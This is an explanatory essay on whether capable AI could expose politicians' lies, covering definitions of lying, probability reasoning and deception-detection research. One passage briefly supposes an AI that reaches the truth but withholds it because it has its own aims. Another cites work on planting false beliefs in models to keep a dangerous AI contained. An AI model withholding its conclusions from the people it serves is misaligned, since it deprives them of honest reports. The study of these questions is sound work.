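# Would a sufficiently capable AI expose human lies and falsehoods?

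## What it means to expose a lie

Exposing a lie means proving to the people who heard it that the speaker did not believe it. Lawyers try to do this by cross-examining witnesses, and journalists by comparing statements with documents. Some police forces use the polygraph, a machine that records breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. Some people expect that an artificial intelligence (AI) that reasons better than human experts would see through false claims, including those of politicians, and so make lying hard to sustain. Whether they are right depends partly on how capable such systems become and partly on what "seeing through" a claim involves, since the phrase covers several achievements and an AI could manage some without the others.

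The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Tarsney (2024) explains in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that a model learning to predict text can also pick up facts and learn to simulate some human reasoning, though it may assert invented facts with complete confidence, a fault known as hallucination. Developers can also connect a model to a search engine or an archive. The model writes a query, the connected software runs it and returns the text it finds, and the model then writes either another query or an answer that cites the pages. This lets the model use whatever someone has recorded and made available, which includes what a speaker privately thought only if it left a trace.

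### Falsehoods, lies and misleading statements

A falsehood is a statement that is not true, whatever the speaker believes. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a speaker lies by telling someone else something the speaker believes is false, intending that person to believe it.

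Each part of this definition excludes something that people loosely call lying. The speaker has to make a statement, in words or another conventional sign such as a nod, so a minister does not lie by keeping quiet about a scandal. The speaker also has to believe the statement is false and address it to someone, though that can be a whole television audience. Finally, the speaker has to want the hearer to believe it, which excludes novelists and people being ironic. A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, whereas deceiving someone requires causing a false belief.

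Philosophers disagree most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Several say that a witness who fears the defendant is lying when he gives testimony he knows the whole court will disbelieve. Such bald-faced lies matter little to the question of exposure, since the audience already knows they are false. A disagreement about what the speaker must believe matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the view of Thomas Carson and Seana Shiffrin that a speaker can lie without believing the statement false, as long as he does not believe it true. A politician who announces an unchecked figure as fact would be lying on their view but not on the traditional one.

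The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit* (1988), distinguished speech of roughly this kind from lying and called it bullshit. The bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, though it may be, and he hides this indifference. The liar has to keep track of the facts, because he wants to replace a particular truth with a particular falsehood and must make the falsehood fit everything around it. "It is impossible for someone to lie unless he thinks he knows the truth," Frankfurt wrote.

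Frankfurt later accepted that a single statement can be both a lie and bullshit. An advertiser, for example, may not care whether his copy is true and also know that it is false. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, explore telling the cases apart by asking whether the speaker would have said the same thing for the same reason if he or she had believed the opposite. In their example, a Fourth of July orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic, although her own research has convinced her that it never happened. She would have told it for the same reason if she had believed it, so she is both lying and bullshitting. A man who invents a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation is only lying, since his reason for mentioning a real dinner would have been that it was real.

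The test depends on what a speaker would have done in other circumstances, which no transcript records. Detecting lies is also difficult when a speaker never bothered to form a belief, because a lie is a mismatch between what a person says and what they believe.

A misleading statement leads the hearer to a false belief by selection, framing or implication, though the statement itself may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship" as an example. It was true in the present tense, but Clinton intended people to hear it as a denial that there had ever been one. Tarsney imagines a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under a plan, knowing that everyone will.

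### Four test cases

Suppose a prime minister tells parliament that burglary fell last year, relying on a figure that the statistics office later withdraws because of a counting error. The statement is false, but the prime minister has not lied. Anyone who checks the claim against the corrected figures will be right to call it false, but calling it a lie would be unfair to the prime minister.

On the traditional definition, a person can also lie by saying something true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but tells the guards that he is in the cemetery. Gris turns out to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied on this definition, although a perfect fact-checker would have rated his statement true. Some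 researchers have argued that ordinary speakers, unlike the philosophers, call a statement a lie only if it is false. *Does lying require objective falsity?* reports three experiments against that view and concludes that the everyday concept does not require falsity either.

A true but misleading statistic is harder to classify. Suppose a finance minister says that average pay rose by 4% last year but leaves out that prices rose by 6%. The figure is correct, but many listeners will conclude that people are better off when the average worker can buy less than before. By the traditional definition, the minister has not lied, because he believes his statement, but the public may disagree. *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?*, a study of 300 people, found that participants think it is possible to lie indirectly, for example by implication, and that their verdicts depend on how far the speaker seems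 to have committed himself to the false message. An AI that marked the minister's statement "true" would be correct about the statement but miss the deception. Marking it "a lie" would match how some of the audience use the word, but would give the minister an easy rebuttal.

Political campaigns consist largely of promises, and these pose a separate problem because the event that would fulfil or break a promise has not happened when the speaker makes it. In *Lying by promising*, Marsili tested whether people count insincere promises as lies. Each of 166 Americans read one short story in which a man called Coco promises either to stay off drink or to repair a friend's car. When Coco neither intended nor expected to keep his word, 95% said that he had lied. When he did not intend to stay sober but believed that he almost certainly would, 40 of 44 said he had lied. When he intended to repair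 the car but did not believe he would manage it, 30 of 41 did. Marsili then asked new participants about these two mixed cases and let them call the promise deceptive as well as a lie, in case the first group had said "lie" for lack of a milder word. About nine in ten still called it a lie.

Most people consider an insincere promise a lie, and showing that a promise was insincere requires evidence of the speaker's state of mind. Whether the promise was kept shows little, because a sincere speaker may be unable to keep it if circumstances change or parliament votes down a bill, and an insincere speaker may be forced to keep it.

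### Three separate tasks

Exposing a lie involves three tasks: finding that a statement is false, finding that the speaker knew it was false, and making these findings public and getting the relevant audience to accept them. A correct verdict on the statement or the speaker is only detection until the third task is done.

The case for invading Iraq shows how much these can differ. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, inspectors working for the American-led coalition searched the country, and in 2004 they reported that they had found no stockpiles. That all but settled whether the claim was true, but people still argue about whether the leaders who made it believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that plainly echoes the case, in which "George" says that the enemy has such weapons.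 If he believes it, he is not lying, however wrong he is. Intelligence agencies had told both governments that the weapons existed, which supports the view that the leaders were sincerely mistaken. Critics reply that officials presented doubtful reports as certain. That can be true even if the officials believed the weapons existed, because a speaker can believe a conclusion and still lie about how strong the evidence for it is. Only records of what the officials had read and said in private could decide between these accounts. Meanwhile, for years after the inspectors reported, a sizeable share of the American public still told pollsters that Iraq had had the weapons.

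The tasks don't have to come in that order either. A leaked email in which a minister admits he doesn't believe his own claim proves that he lied, even if nobody has checked the claim yet or it turns out, like Ibbieta's, to be true. Audiences also accept mistaken accusations, so a detector that the public trusts but that is often wrong would lead people to believe many false accusations of lying.

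In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) apply the same distinction to AI systems' own statements. They call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. An evaluator can check truthfulness against the world but would have to check honesty against the system's beliefs. They recommend truthfulness as the standard, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI to believe something, and partly because an honesty standard gives a system that gains from asserting a falsehood an incentive to come to believe it.

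People can escape the charge of lying in the same way. A politician who has convinced himself of a convenient claim is no longer lying when he repeats it, and even someone who could read his beliefs perfectly would find no lie. Evans and colleagues avoid the problem with the idea of a "negligent falsehood", a statement that an AI system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A similar standard for people would depend on what the speaker ought to have known. An AI with access to the public record could often judge that even when it could not tell what the speaker believed. But saying that someone should have known better is a weaker charge than saying he lied, and an AI would have to establish the stronger charge to expose a lie.

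Evidence that a false statement is a lie is usually indirect. Tarsney points out that it can be hard to tell a lie from a sincere mistake, even though people have an inborn ability to infer what others are thinking, can introspect, and can use an understanding of human psychology that cultures have built up over thousands of years. A language model can draw on the written part of that understanding. Whether this lets it identify lies better than people do is an empirical question.

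### What "reliably" requires

Every test of a detector needs a ground truth, the independently established fact against which an evaluator scores each verdict. An audited account or a court record might establish that a statement is false, but the ground truth for a lie has to include what the speaker believed. Experimenters can instruct some participants to lie, but outside the laboratory, information about what speakers believed is scarce.

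Two numbers then describe a detector's performance. Sensitivity is the share of lies that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of truthful statements that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, because a detector that flags every statement has a sensitivity of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%. A reliable detector combines high sensitivity with a low false-positive rate. The low false-positive rate matters especially in politics, where a wrong accusation can end a career or swing a vote.

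The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is false than if it is true. A politician's indignant denial has a ratio close to 1, because guilty and innocent people both issue denials, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion. A bank record that almost certainly wouldn't exist unless the denial were false has a very high ratio. The same calculation applies to a detector's output, with lies in place of false claims. If a detector flags 80 of every 100 lies and 20 of every 100 truthful statements, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.

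How much confidence a flag deserves also depends on the base rate, the share of examined statements that are actually lies or falsehoods. When lies are rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct flags. In a politician's speeches, the base rate of lies will normally be lower than the base rate of falsehoods, because some falsehoods are honest mistakes, so a rate measured for one cannot be used for the other.

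Good results on a single test are still not enough. A system may do well on the kind of statement it was developed on because it has learned something peculiar to that material, such as the phrasing that liars in one experiment happened to use, and then fail on a new topic or group of speakers. The test must also include people who are trying to beat the system, because politicians and their advisers would study a lie detector that threatened them and change what they say and write down until it no longer caught them.

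## The argument that a capable AI would see through lies

People hoped for a mechanical way to settle disputes long before anyone could build one. In the 1670s the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz was planning a notation, the universal characteristic, in which each simple idea would have its own sign and complex ideas would be combinations of signs. Reasoning would then become calculation, as in algebra, and a fallacy would be as visible on paper as a spelling mistake. Leibniz imagined two philosophers who disagree taking up their pens, calling in a friend to arbitrate if they wish, and saying "Let us calculate!" (Couturat, 2012, *The Logic of Leibniz*). He thought even unwilling opponents would have to accept the answer, because nobody can dispute a correct sum.

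Leibniz also wrote that the method could yield only what a mind, however great, could draw "from what is given". If two ministers disagree about how many burglaries the police recorded last year, reasoning cannot settle the dispute, and someone has to look up the figure. A perfect calculus could detect a speaker's contradictions but not a false story that was consistent.

Twentieth-century novelists imagined a machine that examines the speaker instead. In James Halperin's *The Truth Machine* (1996), a genius invents an infallible lie detector, and soon every citizen has to pass a test on it to get a job or a licence. According to the Dallas Observer's review, *Nothing But The Truth*, one result is that "politicians discover honesty". In Randall Garrett's earlier story "The Best Policy" (1957), aliens kidnap a scientist and question him with what they call a lie detector. He realises that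 it responds only to whether a statement is objectively true, and he uses this loophole, choosing his words carefully to convince them that humans have supernatural powers.

The modern argument about AI is that events leave traces in many places, so a false account of them has to fit much evidence that the liar did not create. It does not require a perfect notation or a machine that reads minds.

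### Why a false belief is hard to maintain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make part of this argument in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn that AI smarter than people could wipe out humanity, and here they respond to people who hope to keep a dangerous AI harmless by deceiving it, for example by convincing it that it lives in a simulation.

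Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a developer might get an immature AI to believe that the Earth is flat by training it on text in which only flat-earthers discuss the subject. They expect the belief to collapse as the AI gets better at predicting the world, because the Earth's roundness affects so many other things. It changes how distant ships look on the horizon, and an observer can also deduce it from the orbits of the planets. Eratosthenes worked out the Earth's circumference more than two thousand years ago from the different shadows that the sun cast in two Egyptian cities. To protect the false belief, the developer would have to keep the AI from learning about shadows, tides and trigonometry, which would cripple it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any lie creates this kind of conflict with the truth.

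They argue that the world is too complicated for a good predictor to store its beliefs as separate entries in a table, so it needs general machinery for noticing surprises, forming hypotheses and testing them. An AI with this machinery might notice that the distances between three cities don't fit a triangle drawn on a flat surface, and then look for the reason. Deleting its belief that the Earth is round would leave the machinery in place, and the AI could rediscover the fact, just as a scientist who somehow forgot it soon would. Even a tiny anomaly can help expose a false theory. In the nineteenth century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit differed very slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, which helped Einstein show that the theory was wrong. The flat-earth theory has far larger inconsistencies.

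Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build a brilliant predictor with one false belief, but they doubt that anyone could do it with today's methods.

Present-day models are easier to mislead. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that small models can learn to treat false statements as true, though less firmly when users push back or when the falsehood contradicts something the model knows well. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that one model rated many of its training documents as highly artificial and still changed its beliefs to match them. So a model can have reason to distrust a source and believe its falsehoods anyway. Both studies used models much weaker than those Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and their argument would predict the finding that models hold falsehoods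 less firmly when these contradict facts they know well.

How far the argument extends to human lies depends on what the lie is about. If a finance minister falsely says that prices fell last year, there is evidence against him in shop receipts, company accounts and tax revenue. But if he falsely denies discussing a contract with his brother, the only evidence may be the two men's memories.

### Why fabrication becomes more expensive

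*The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to human deception. The essay starts from the common fear that AI will flood the world with deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings and videos that look or sound real. It accepts that this could happen if nobody found practical defences, but predicts that sustained deception will become harder in the long run.

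People, companies and governments generate data whenever they act, and devices such as phones and doorbell cameras record more and more of it. The records agree with one another because the same events produced them. A fabricated account has to agree with these records too, for as long as anyone keeps and analyses them. An earlier draft, *Deception after the erosion of secrecy*, says that a lie has to remain "globally consistent", whereas a true account is consistent without any effort.

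Imagine a minister who secretly met a donor one evening and says he was at home. Fifty years ago he might have needed only his driver and a restaurant owner to keep quiet. Today his phone, the donor's phone, a card payment and several cameras may all have left records. Suppose he has a 90% chance of making each record fit his story, independently of the others, and a single failure exposes him. His chance of getting away with it is 81% with two records, 35% with ten and about 0.5% with fifty.

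The author concedes that his argument rests partly on the assumption that, on most important matters, checking a claim takes much less effort than fabricating a coherent false one. He expects the difference to vary by subject and thinks lying may still be worthwhile where few sensors record events or where events are close to random. In the draft, he admits that he has "no proof" that the advantage of truth over fabrication will keep growing, and he adds the condition that tools for detecting fakes keep pace with tools for making them.

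The other assumption, which he considers much more critical, is that sensors, data centres and AI systems stay in many hands. Whoever controls enough of them can manipulate information almost at will. If the minister's own government holds all fifty records, one order may be enough to alter them all, and the minister's chance of success could return to 90%. The author therefore expects that serious lying will mostly be limited to large actors. Lying would still harm them, since an organisation that plans around its own falsehoods keeps running into facts that contradict them, but under centralised control a fabrication could last almost indefinitely. This is a large exception to the hope that AI will expose politicians, because governments are among the largest actors and keep many of the records that would be used against them.

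Where lying does become impractical, the author expects people who want to mislead to compete for control of attention instead, by influencing which facts the public notices, how those facts are grouped and what words describe them. He compares this to chess with a clock, where both players see the whole board but neither has time to consider every line of play. The finance minister who announced a pay rise without mentioning prices was already doing this, and more cameras and better databases would only confirm his figure. If the forecast is right, a successful AI lie detector would lead people to replace some of their lies with true but misleading statements. The essay has no measurements to support the forecast, so it is best read as an argument about incentives.

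### How weak traces add up

Both arguments depend on many small pieces of evidence being worth more together than separately. Probability theory shows how much more. Odds compare the probability that a claim is false with the probability that it is true, so even odds, or 1 to 1, mean that either is equally likely. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

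The ratios can be multiplied like this only if the traces are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, finding one trace would not change the probability of finding the next.

Suppose the minister's denial that he met the donor is initially as likely to be false as true. His official diary has an unexplained two-hour gap, which would appear 40% of the time if the denial were false and 20% of the time if it were true. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that the denial is false become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. That is too low to convict him fairly. But if an investigator finds ten independent traces, each as weak as this one, the odds become 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the denial is false rises to 99.9%.

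Now suppose that the ten traces are newspaper reports of the meeting, and that all ten repeat the story of one anonymous official. If the official is twice as likely to tell the story when it is true as when it is false, the first report has a likelihood ratio of 2. The other nine papers would have copied the story either way, so each of their reports has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. Most real cases fall between these extremes. For example, ten reports that go back to three independent officials give odds of 8 to 1.

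The starting odds matter as well. If only one in a hundred such denials is false, ten independent traces raise the probability that this one is false to 91%, while ten copies of one trace raise it to 2%.

An AI that can search almost everywhere could also build a case against almost anybody if it reported only what it found. Suppose it looks for fifty independent traces and finds ten. Each trace would again appear 40% of the time if the denial were false and 20% of the time if it were true. Reported alone, the ten traces look like odds of 1,024 to 1 against the minister. But the forty missing traces are evidence too. Each had a 60% chance of being absent if the denial was false and an 80% chance if it was true, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying 1,024 by 0.75 forty times gives about 0.01, or odds of roughly 97 to 1 that the minister is telling the truth. A truthful minister would leave ten traces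 out of fifty on average.

Greater capability would help an AI to find traces and combine them correctly. An investigator who has to read a million emails will miss things, and few people can keep track of hundreds of small probabilities. Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) distinguishes surveillance, which shows where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, from spying, which reveals what they said. It argues that the need for human labour has always limited spying, and that AI removes much of that limit. This matters for detecting lies because a record of the minister's movements can show that his denial is false, but it may take a record of his conversations to show whether he made a claim in good faith.

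A more capable AI cannot make dependent evidence independent. It might notice that ten articles misspell the same name and conclude that nine copied the first. Its odds would then rightly fall from 1,024:1 to 2:1. It could look for a second witness, but if nobody else saw the meeting and no device recorded it, better reasoning would not produce one. Leibniz's limit still applies, since even a superhuman intellect has to work from what is given.

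### The political version

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, was optimistic about what advanced AI could do for politics in a 2024 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He expects it to make progress on questions that people now treat as matters of opinion because the answers are difficult or expensive to find. One of his examples is distinguishing politicians' lies from the truth.

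Shulman imagines an adviser called HonestGPT, which publishes estimates that everyone knows are the best available. A politician who ignored its advice would look much worse to voters if things then went wrong, because they would know he had been warned. One who made an unpopular but sensible decision could cite the advice in his defence. Political leaders would also want accurate advice for themselves, and they could have their allies build or audit the system that provided it. Voters might similarly trust an adviser from their own side. Shulman suggests that a conservative suspicious of vaccines could hear the case for them from an AI that other conservatives had made.

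This could affect elections even if most people paid no attention. Shulman says that if 5% of voters acted as swing voters based on such advice, the effect could be enormous. In a two-party race, if 5% of voters switch from one party to the other, the gap between the parties moves by ten percentage points, more than the margin in many elections.

His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding and that people will largely converge on empirical truth "wherever it exists". But he also thinks the effects could be very bad. People often prefer news that flatters their side, and they would have reason to doubt a chatbot that recommended regulations favourable to the company that made it. AI could also help people argue for the many falsehoods that few experts will defend. Very few scientists will defend the view that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, for instance,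 so its supporters struggle to produce convincing material. With cheap AI labour, they could produce as much as they liked.

The HonestGPT example is persuasive partly because Shulman stipulates that everyone knows the adviser's estimate is the best one. If voters disagreed about that, they would still argue about whom to trust.

### What else the argument needs

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their conclusion is about what an AI would believe. An AI could be almost impossible to fool and still expose nobody. It might lack access to the relevant records, or it might reach the right conclusion and keep it to itself, especially if it had its own aims, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. It might also tell the truth to people who could not check it and did not want to hear it. The LessWrong essay relates the argument more closely to human affairs, but easy checking exposes a lie only if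 someone does the checking and the audience accepts the result.

Six premises would close the gap:

1. Inference: a capable AI can work out from the evidence it has whether a statement is false and whether the speaker knew it.
2. Evidence: enough independent traces exist of what happened and what the speaker believed, and the AI can obtain them.
3. Confirmation: people who could not have reached the AI's verdict themselves can still check that it is right.
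4. Honest report: the AI tells people what it has actually concluded.
5. Resistance to adapting liars: the AI continues to catch lies after liars have learned how it works and changed their behaviour.
6. Public acceptance: the people whom the lie was meant to deceive accept the verdict.

An AI can expose a particular lie only if all six premises hold for it, so small shortfalls in each premise compound. If each premise holds for nine in ten of the lies that satisfy the ones before it, the AI exposes 53% of lies. If each holds for seven in ten, it exposes 12%.

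A modest rate of exposure could deter lying if the penalty were large enough. Suppose exposure would hurt a politician four times as much as a successful lie would help him. Lying would then hurt him on average once the chance of exposure passed 20%, so he would be deterred in the first case but not in the second. This calculation assumes the AI rarely accuses truthful speakers. A politician who expects to be called a liar whatever he says has much less reason to tell the truth.

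## Detecting lies from how people speak

The most direct way for an AI to expose a lie would be to recognise it from the speaker's words, voice or face. An AI that could do this would not need to check any facts. It could judge whether a minister believed his own claim while he was still making it, even if the claim was about private conversations or intentions, which often leave no records.

People are bad at detecting lies. A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of earlier studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. These people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. A polygraph adds physical measurements such as pulse, but a racing pulse is a sign of stress, which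 honest people can also feel when someone suspects them of lying.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people have good reason to be trusting. According to his truth-default theory, most communication is honest, so people believe each other unless something makes them suspicious. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception, but someone judging only the statement has neither.

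### What software has achieved

To automate the task, researchers collect statements, label them as honest or deceptive, and convert the words into numbers. They then train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the two apart. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of this work on written and transcribed statements. It covers 289 reports describing 6,136 models, 3,653 of which had enough information to include in a meta-analysis. Their pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), compared with 50% for guessing.

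That is much better than unaided human judgment and better than early software, which counted particular kinds of words and reached about 55%. But it is close to what people can do with a careful method. Trained coders who score transcripts by hand for features such as sensory detail reach about 70%. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% in standard interviews. Loconte and colleagues infer that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, since such different methods all reach about the same level.

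More sophisticated AI has barely improved lie detection. Language models that researchers had trained further on examples of lies beat simpler statistical methods by 3.5 percentage points. Newer large language models did 1.2 points worse than the simpler methods, perhaps because researchers mostly gave them only instructions and a statement to judge, without special training. Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025 and again in January 2026 to add the rest of 2025, leaving out one database whose results had become unreliable. Their review therefore contains no studies from 2026 and cannot show how the newest models perform.

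The 74.4% may also be too high. A quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from the travel site TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers. A classifier can do well on these by learning differences in how the two groups write that have nothing to do with lying. When researchers tested a classifier on a dataset they had not trained it on, accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average, and in some studies it fell to chance. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models this way. They may also have left disappointing results unpublished. Loconte and colleagues could not test for this statistically, though they tried to limit the problem by including preprints and every model in each report.

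Another weakness is that few of the studies could confirm who was lying. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or video that the researchers had in front of them. Most commonly, researchers told some participants to lie and trusted that they did. In about a quarter of the reports, researchers inferred who was lying from other evidence, such as a court's decision or other people's impressions. Using impressions is close to circular, since people can hardly tell lies from truths.

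Loconte and colleagues estimate that accuracy is 5.7 points higher with instructed lies than with fully verifiable statements, and 5.2 points lower when researchers infer the labels from a plausible source. These estimates are rough. For the least reliable labels, the same statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing, and Loconte and colleagues warn that other differences between the datasets distort this figure.

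### Tests of newer models

Markowitz and Levine tested four large language models, including two from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Those two are newer than any model in the review, though neither is its developer's most powerful. The models judged 700 statements from five published datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game.

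The researchers also tried to give the models expertise. They chose seven theories of deception and asked a leading proponent of each to recommend its most important publications. When nobody suitable replied or agreed, the researchers selected the publications themselves. The instructions for each judgment summarised one theory. In half the trials, software also searched that theory's publications and gave the model the six most relevant passages.

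The models made 39,200 judgments and got 54.6% of them right, almost exactly the human figure. The extra passages made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory mainly changed how often the models judged statements to be lies. They called 88% of statements truthful under truth-default theory, but only 32% under the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that someone could check. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they lacked evidence, but no more information about the statements themselves.

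Even the 54.6% accuracy overstates how well the models did, because the five datasets contained 416 truths and 284 lies, so a judge who believed every statement would have scored 59%. Averaging the share of truths and the share of lies that the models recognised gives a fairer score of about 53%. On this measure, the models scored about 59% with the two theories that focus on the details in a statement, and between 49% and 52% with the other five. Telling a model which details to look for may therefore help a little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models, but it was also the most inclined to believe people, which would have raised its accuracy on these datasets whether or not it was better at spotting lies.

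In 2025, Markowitz and Levine published twelve experiments on AI judges of deception. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to rate people as honest when they talked about their friends and as lying when they were interrogated about cheating. Telling it to act as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy. It seems to have responded more to the kind of conversation than to whether the person was lying. Such a model could rate a politician facing hostile questions as lying for the same reason.

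Miah and colleagues (2025), whose work Markowitz and Levine summarise, found that models such as GPT-4o could reach nearly 80% accuracy on court testimony, although they were only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. But the court recordings include famous cases such as the trial of Jodi Arias, an American convicted of murdering her former boyfriend. A model may have read about the verdict and could then label the testimony correctly without detecting anything in how the witness spoke. In the 2026 experiments, models scored only about 60% on testimony from the same collection.

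Text also leaves out the voice and face. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect lies from video and sound, designed to test whether a detector still works on recordings unlike those it learned from. Competitors could train on clips from courtrooms, laboratory experiments and a game on an American talk show. Of the eighteen teams that submitted results, the winner reached 71.35%, and the next two reached 57.62% and 57.22%.

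The winners used software to measure facial movements, such as blinking and the pull of the lip corners, and to estimate the speaker's emotions. They turned these measurements into written descriptions and had a large language model look for signs of mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppressed feeling. This may be a promising way to use a language model's general knowledge when examples of lies are scarce, although it only matched existing text-based methods. The other two teams' results were worse than they look, because their published scores imply that the lies they correctly flagged made up less than 3% of all clips, and nearly all their accuracy came from correctly labeling honest clips.

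### Why accuracy has stopped rising

One possible reason for the ceiling is that speech contains little information about whether the speaker is lying. If a large group of statements looked and sounded alike in every measurable way, and three quarters of them were lies, even the most intelligent judge could do no better than call them all lies and be wrong about a quarter of them. If most speech is like this, a superhuman AI would also be limited to around 75% accuracy unless it had other evidence.

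Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, found support for this explanation. They asked people to write arguments for particular statements and to report what they really believed. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. Because people can talk themselves into a position, the later versions of the experiment asked for their beliefs both before and after writing.

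Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying, such as fewer uses of "I" and less detail about times and places. None correlated significantly with deception in these arguments. Some predicted deception weakly in other datasets, but which signs worked varied from one dataset to another. Models that had done well on older datasets scored close to chance on the new one. Large language models tended to call most of the texts honest, and larger models still had this bias. Their explanations suggest that they often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. This would lead them to judge Sartre's prisoner Ibbieta honest, because he accidentally told the truth while trying to lie.

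Writing an argument because a researcher asked for it is an unusual way to lie. The writers had little to lose if a reader realized they were lying, and some may have treated it as a debating exercise. A person hiding a crime might show more strain. But political speech often resembles this task, as when a spokesman defends a policy he privately thinks is a mistake.

The other possible reason is that the training data are too poor. The four collections in the video competition contained only 121 to 1,049 clips each. *DecepGPT* (2026) introduces what it describes as the largest deception dataset from outside a laboratory, with 1,695 samples from four countries' versions of the television game show *To Tell the Truth*. Also, most text research concerns complete fabrications in English, although real liars often mix false details into a true story.

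Wrong labels can also make a detector seem less accurate than it is. If researchers had mislabelled 10% of statements at random, a perfect detector would appear to be only 90% accurate, and one that scored 74.4% would actually be right about 80% of the time. Loconte and colleagues propose combining the existing collections into one large multilingual dataset and training a general model of deception on it. If poor data are the main problem, a far more capable AI could exceed the current accuracy ceiling by learning from fewer examples, or by interviewing many people and verifying their answers.

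The existing evidence better supports the view that speech contains too little information, at least when a stranger makes a short statement. Human coders apply rules that psychologists have already worked out, so they don't need thousands of labelled examples, yet they also reach only about 70% accuracy. Some defects in the data make detectors look more accurate than they are, as with the two sources of hotel reviews, so better data could lower the measured accuracy. Training the same model on increasingly large sets of verified statements would be a good test. If accuracy levelled off early, more data would be unlikely to help.

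An AI would have much more recorded speech from a politician than from a stranger. It could study thousands of hours of a prime minister's speeches and learn how she normally talks, which might reveal changes that a general detector would miss. But to learn how she sounds when lying, it would need many statements that she certainly knew to be false, and someone would have to identify these by other means. Even then, a change in her voice might mean that she was tired or embarrassed by the subject.

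An AI could also ask questions. The better results from demanding interviews suggest that an interviewer can produce signs of lying that would not otherwise appear, though researchers disagree about how well this works. A skilled questioner can also draw out details to check against the evidence, which is a different task from reading the speaker's manner. Both methods require the speaker to agree to answer, and politicians can usually refuse.

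### False accusations when lies are rare

A lie detector that is 75% accurate on a test in which half the statements are lies can be wrong about most of the statements it flags when lies are rare. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 statements, 40 of which are lies. If it detects 75% of the lies and wrongly flags 25% of the honest statements, it flags 30 lies and 240 honest statements. Only 30 of its 270 flags, or 11%, are correct. Believing everyone would give the correct answer for 96% of the statements.

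Before the AI examines a statement, the odds that it is a lie are 1 to 24. The AI flags 75% of lies and 25% of truthful statements, so a flag triples the odds to 1 to 8. For 90% of flags to be right, a flag would have to raise the odds to 9 to 1, multiplying the original odds by 216. If the AI still caught 75% of lies, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 25% to about 0.35%.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Lies caught, out of 40 | Honest statements flagged, out of 960 | Share of flags that are right |
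|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 30 | 240 | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 36 | 96 | 27% |
| 99% | 1% | about 40 | about 10 | 80% |
| 75% | 0.35% | 30 | about 3 | 90% |

Better sensitivity alone would hardly help. Even an AI that caught all 40 lies would need a false-positive rate below 0.5% for 90% of its flags to be correct.

The AI could flag only the statements that look most suspicious, but it would then miss more lies, and how many depends on how its suspicion scores are distributed. Suppose the scores for lies and for honest statements follow two bell curves of the same width, and the detector starts out catching 75% of lies and wrongly flagging 25% of honest statements. It would have to become so cautious that it caught only about one lie in a thousand. Real scores need not follow bell curves, but when they overlap this much, a stricter threshold may achieve little.

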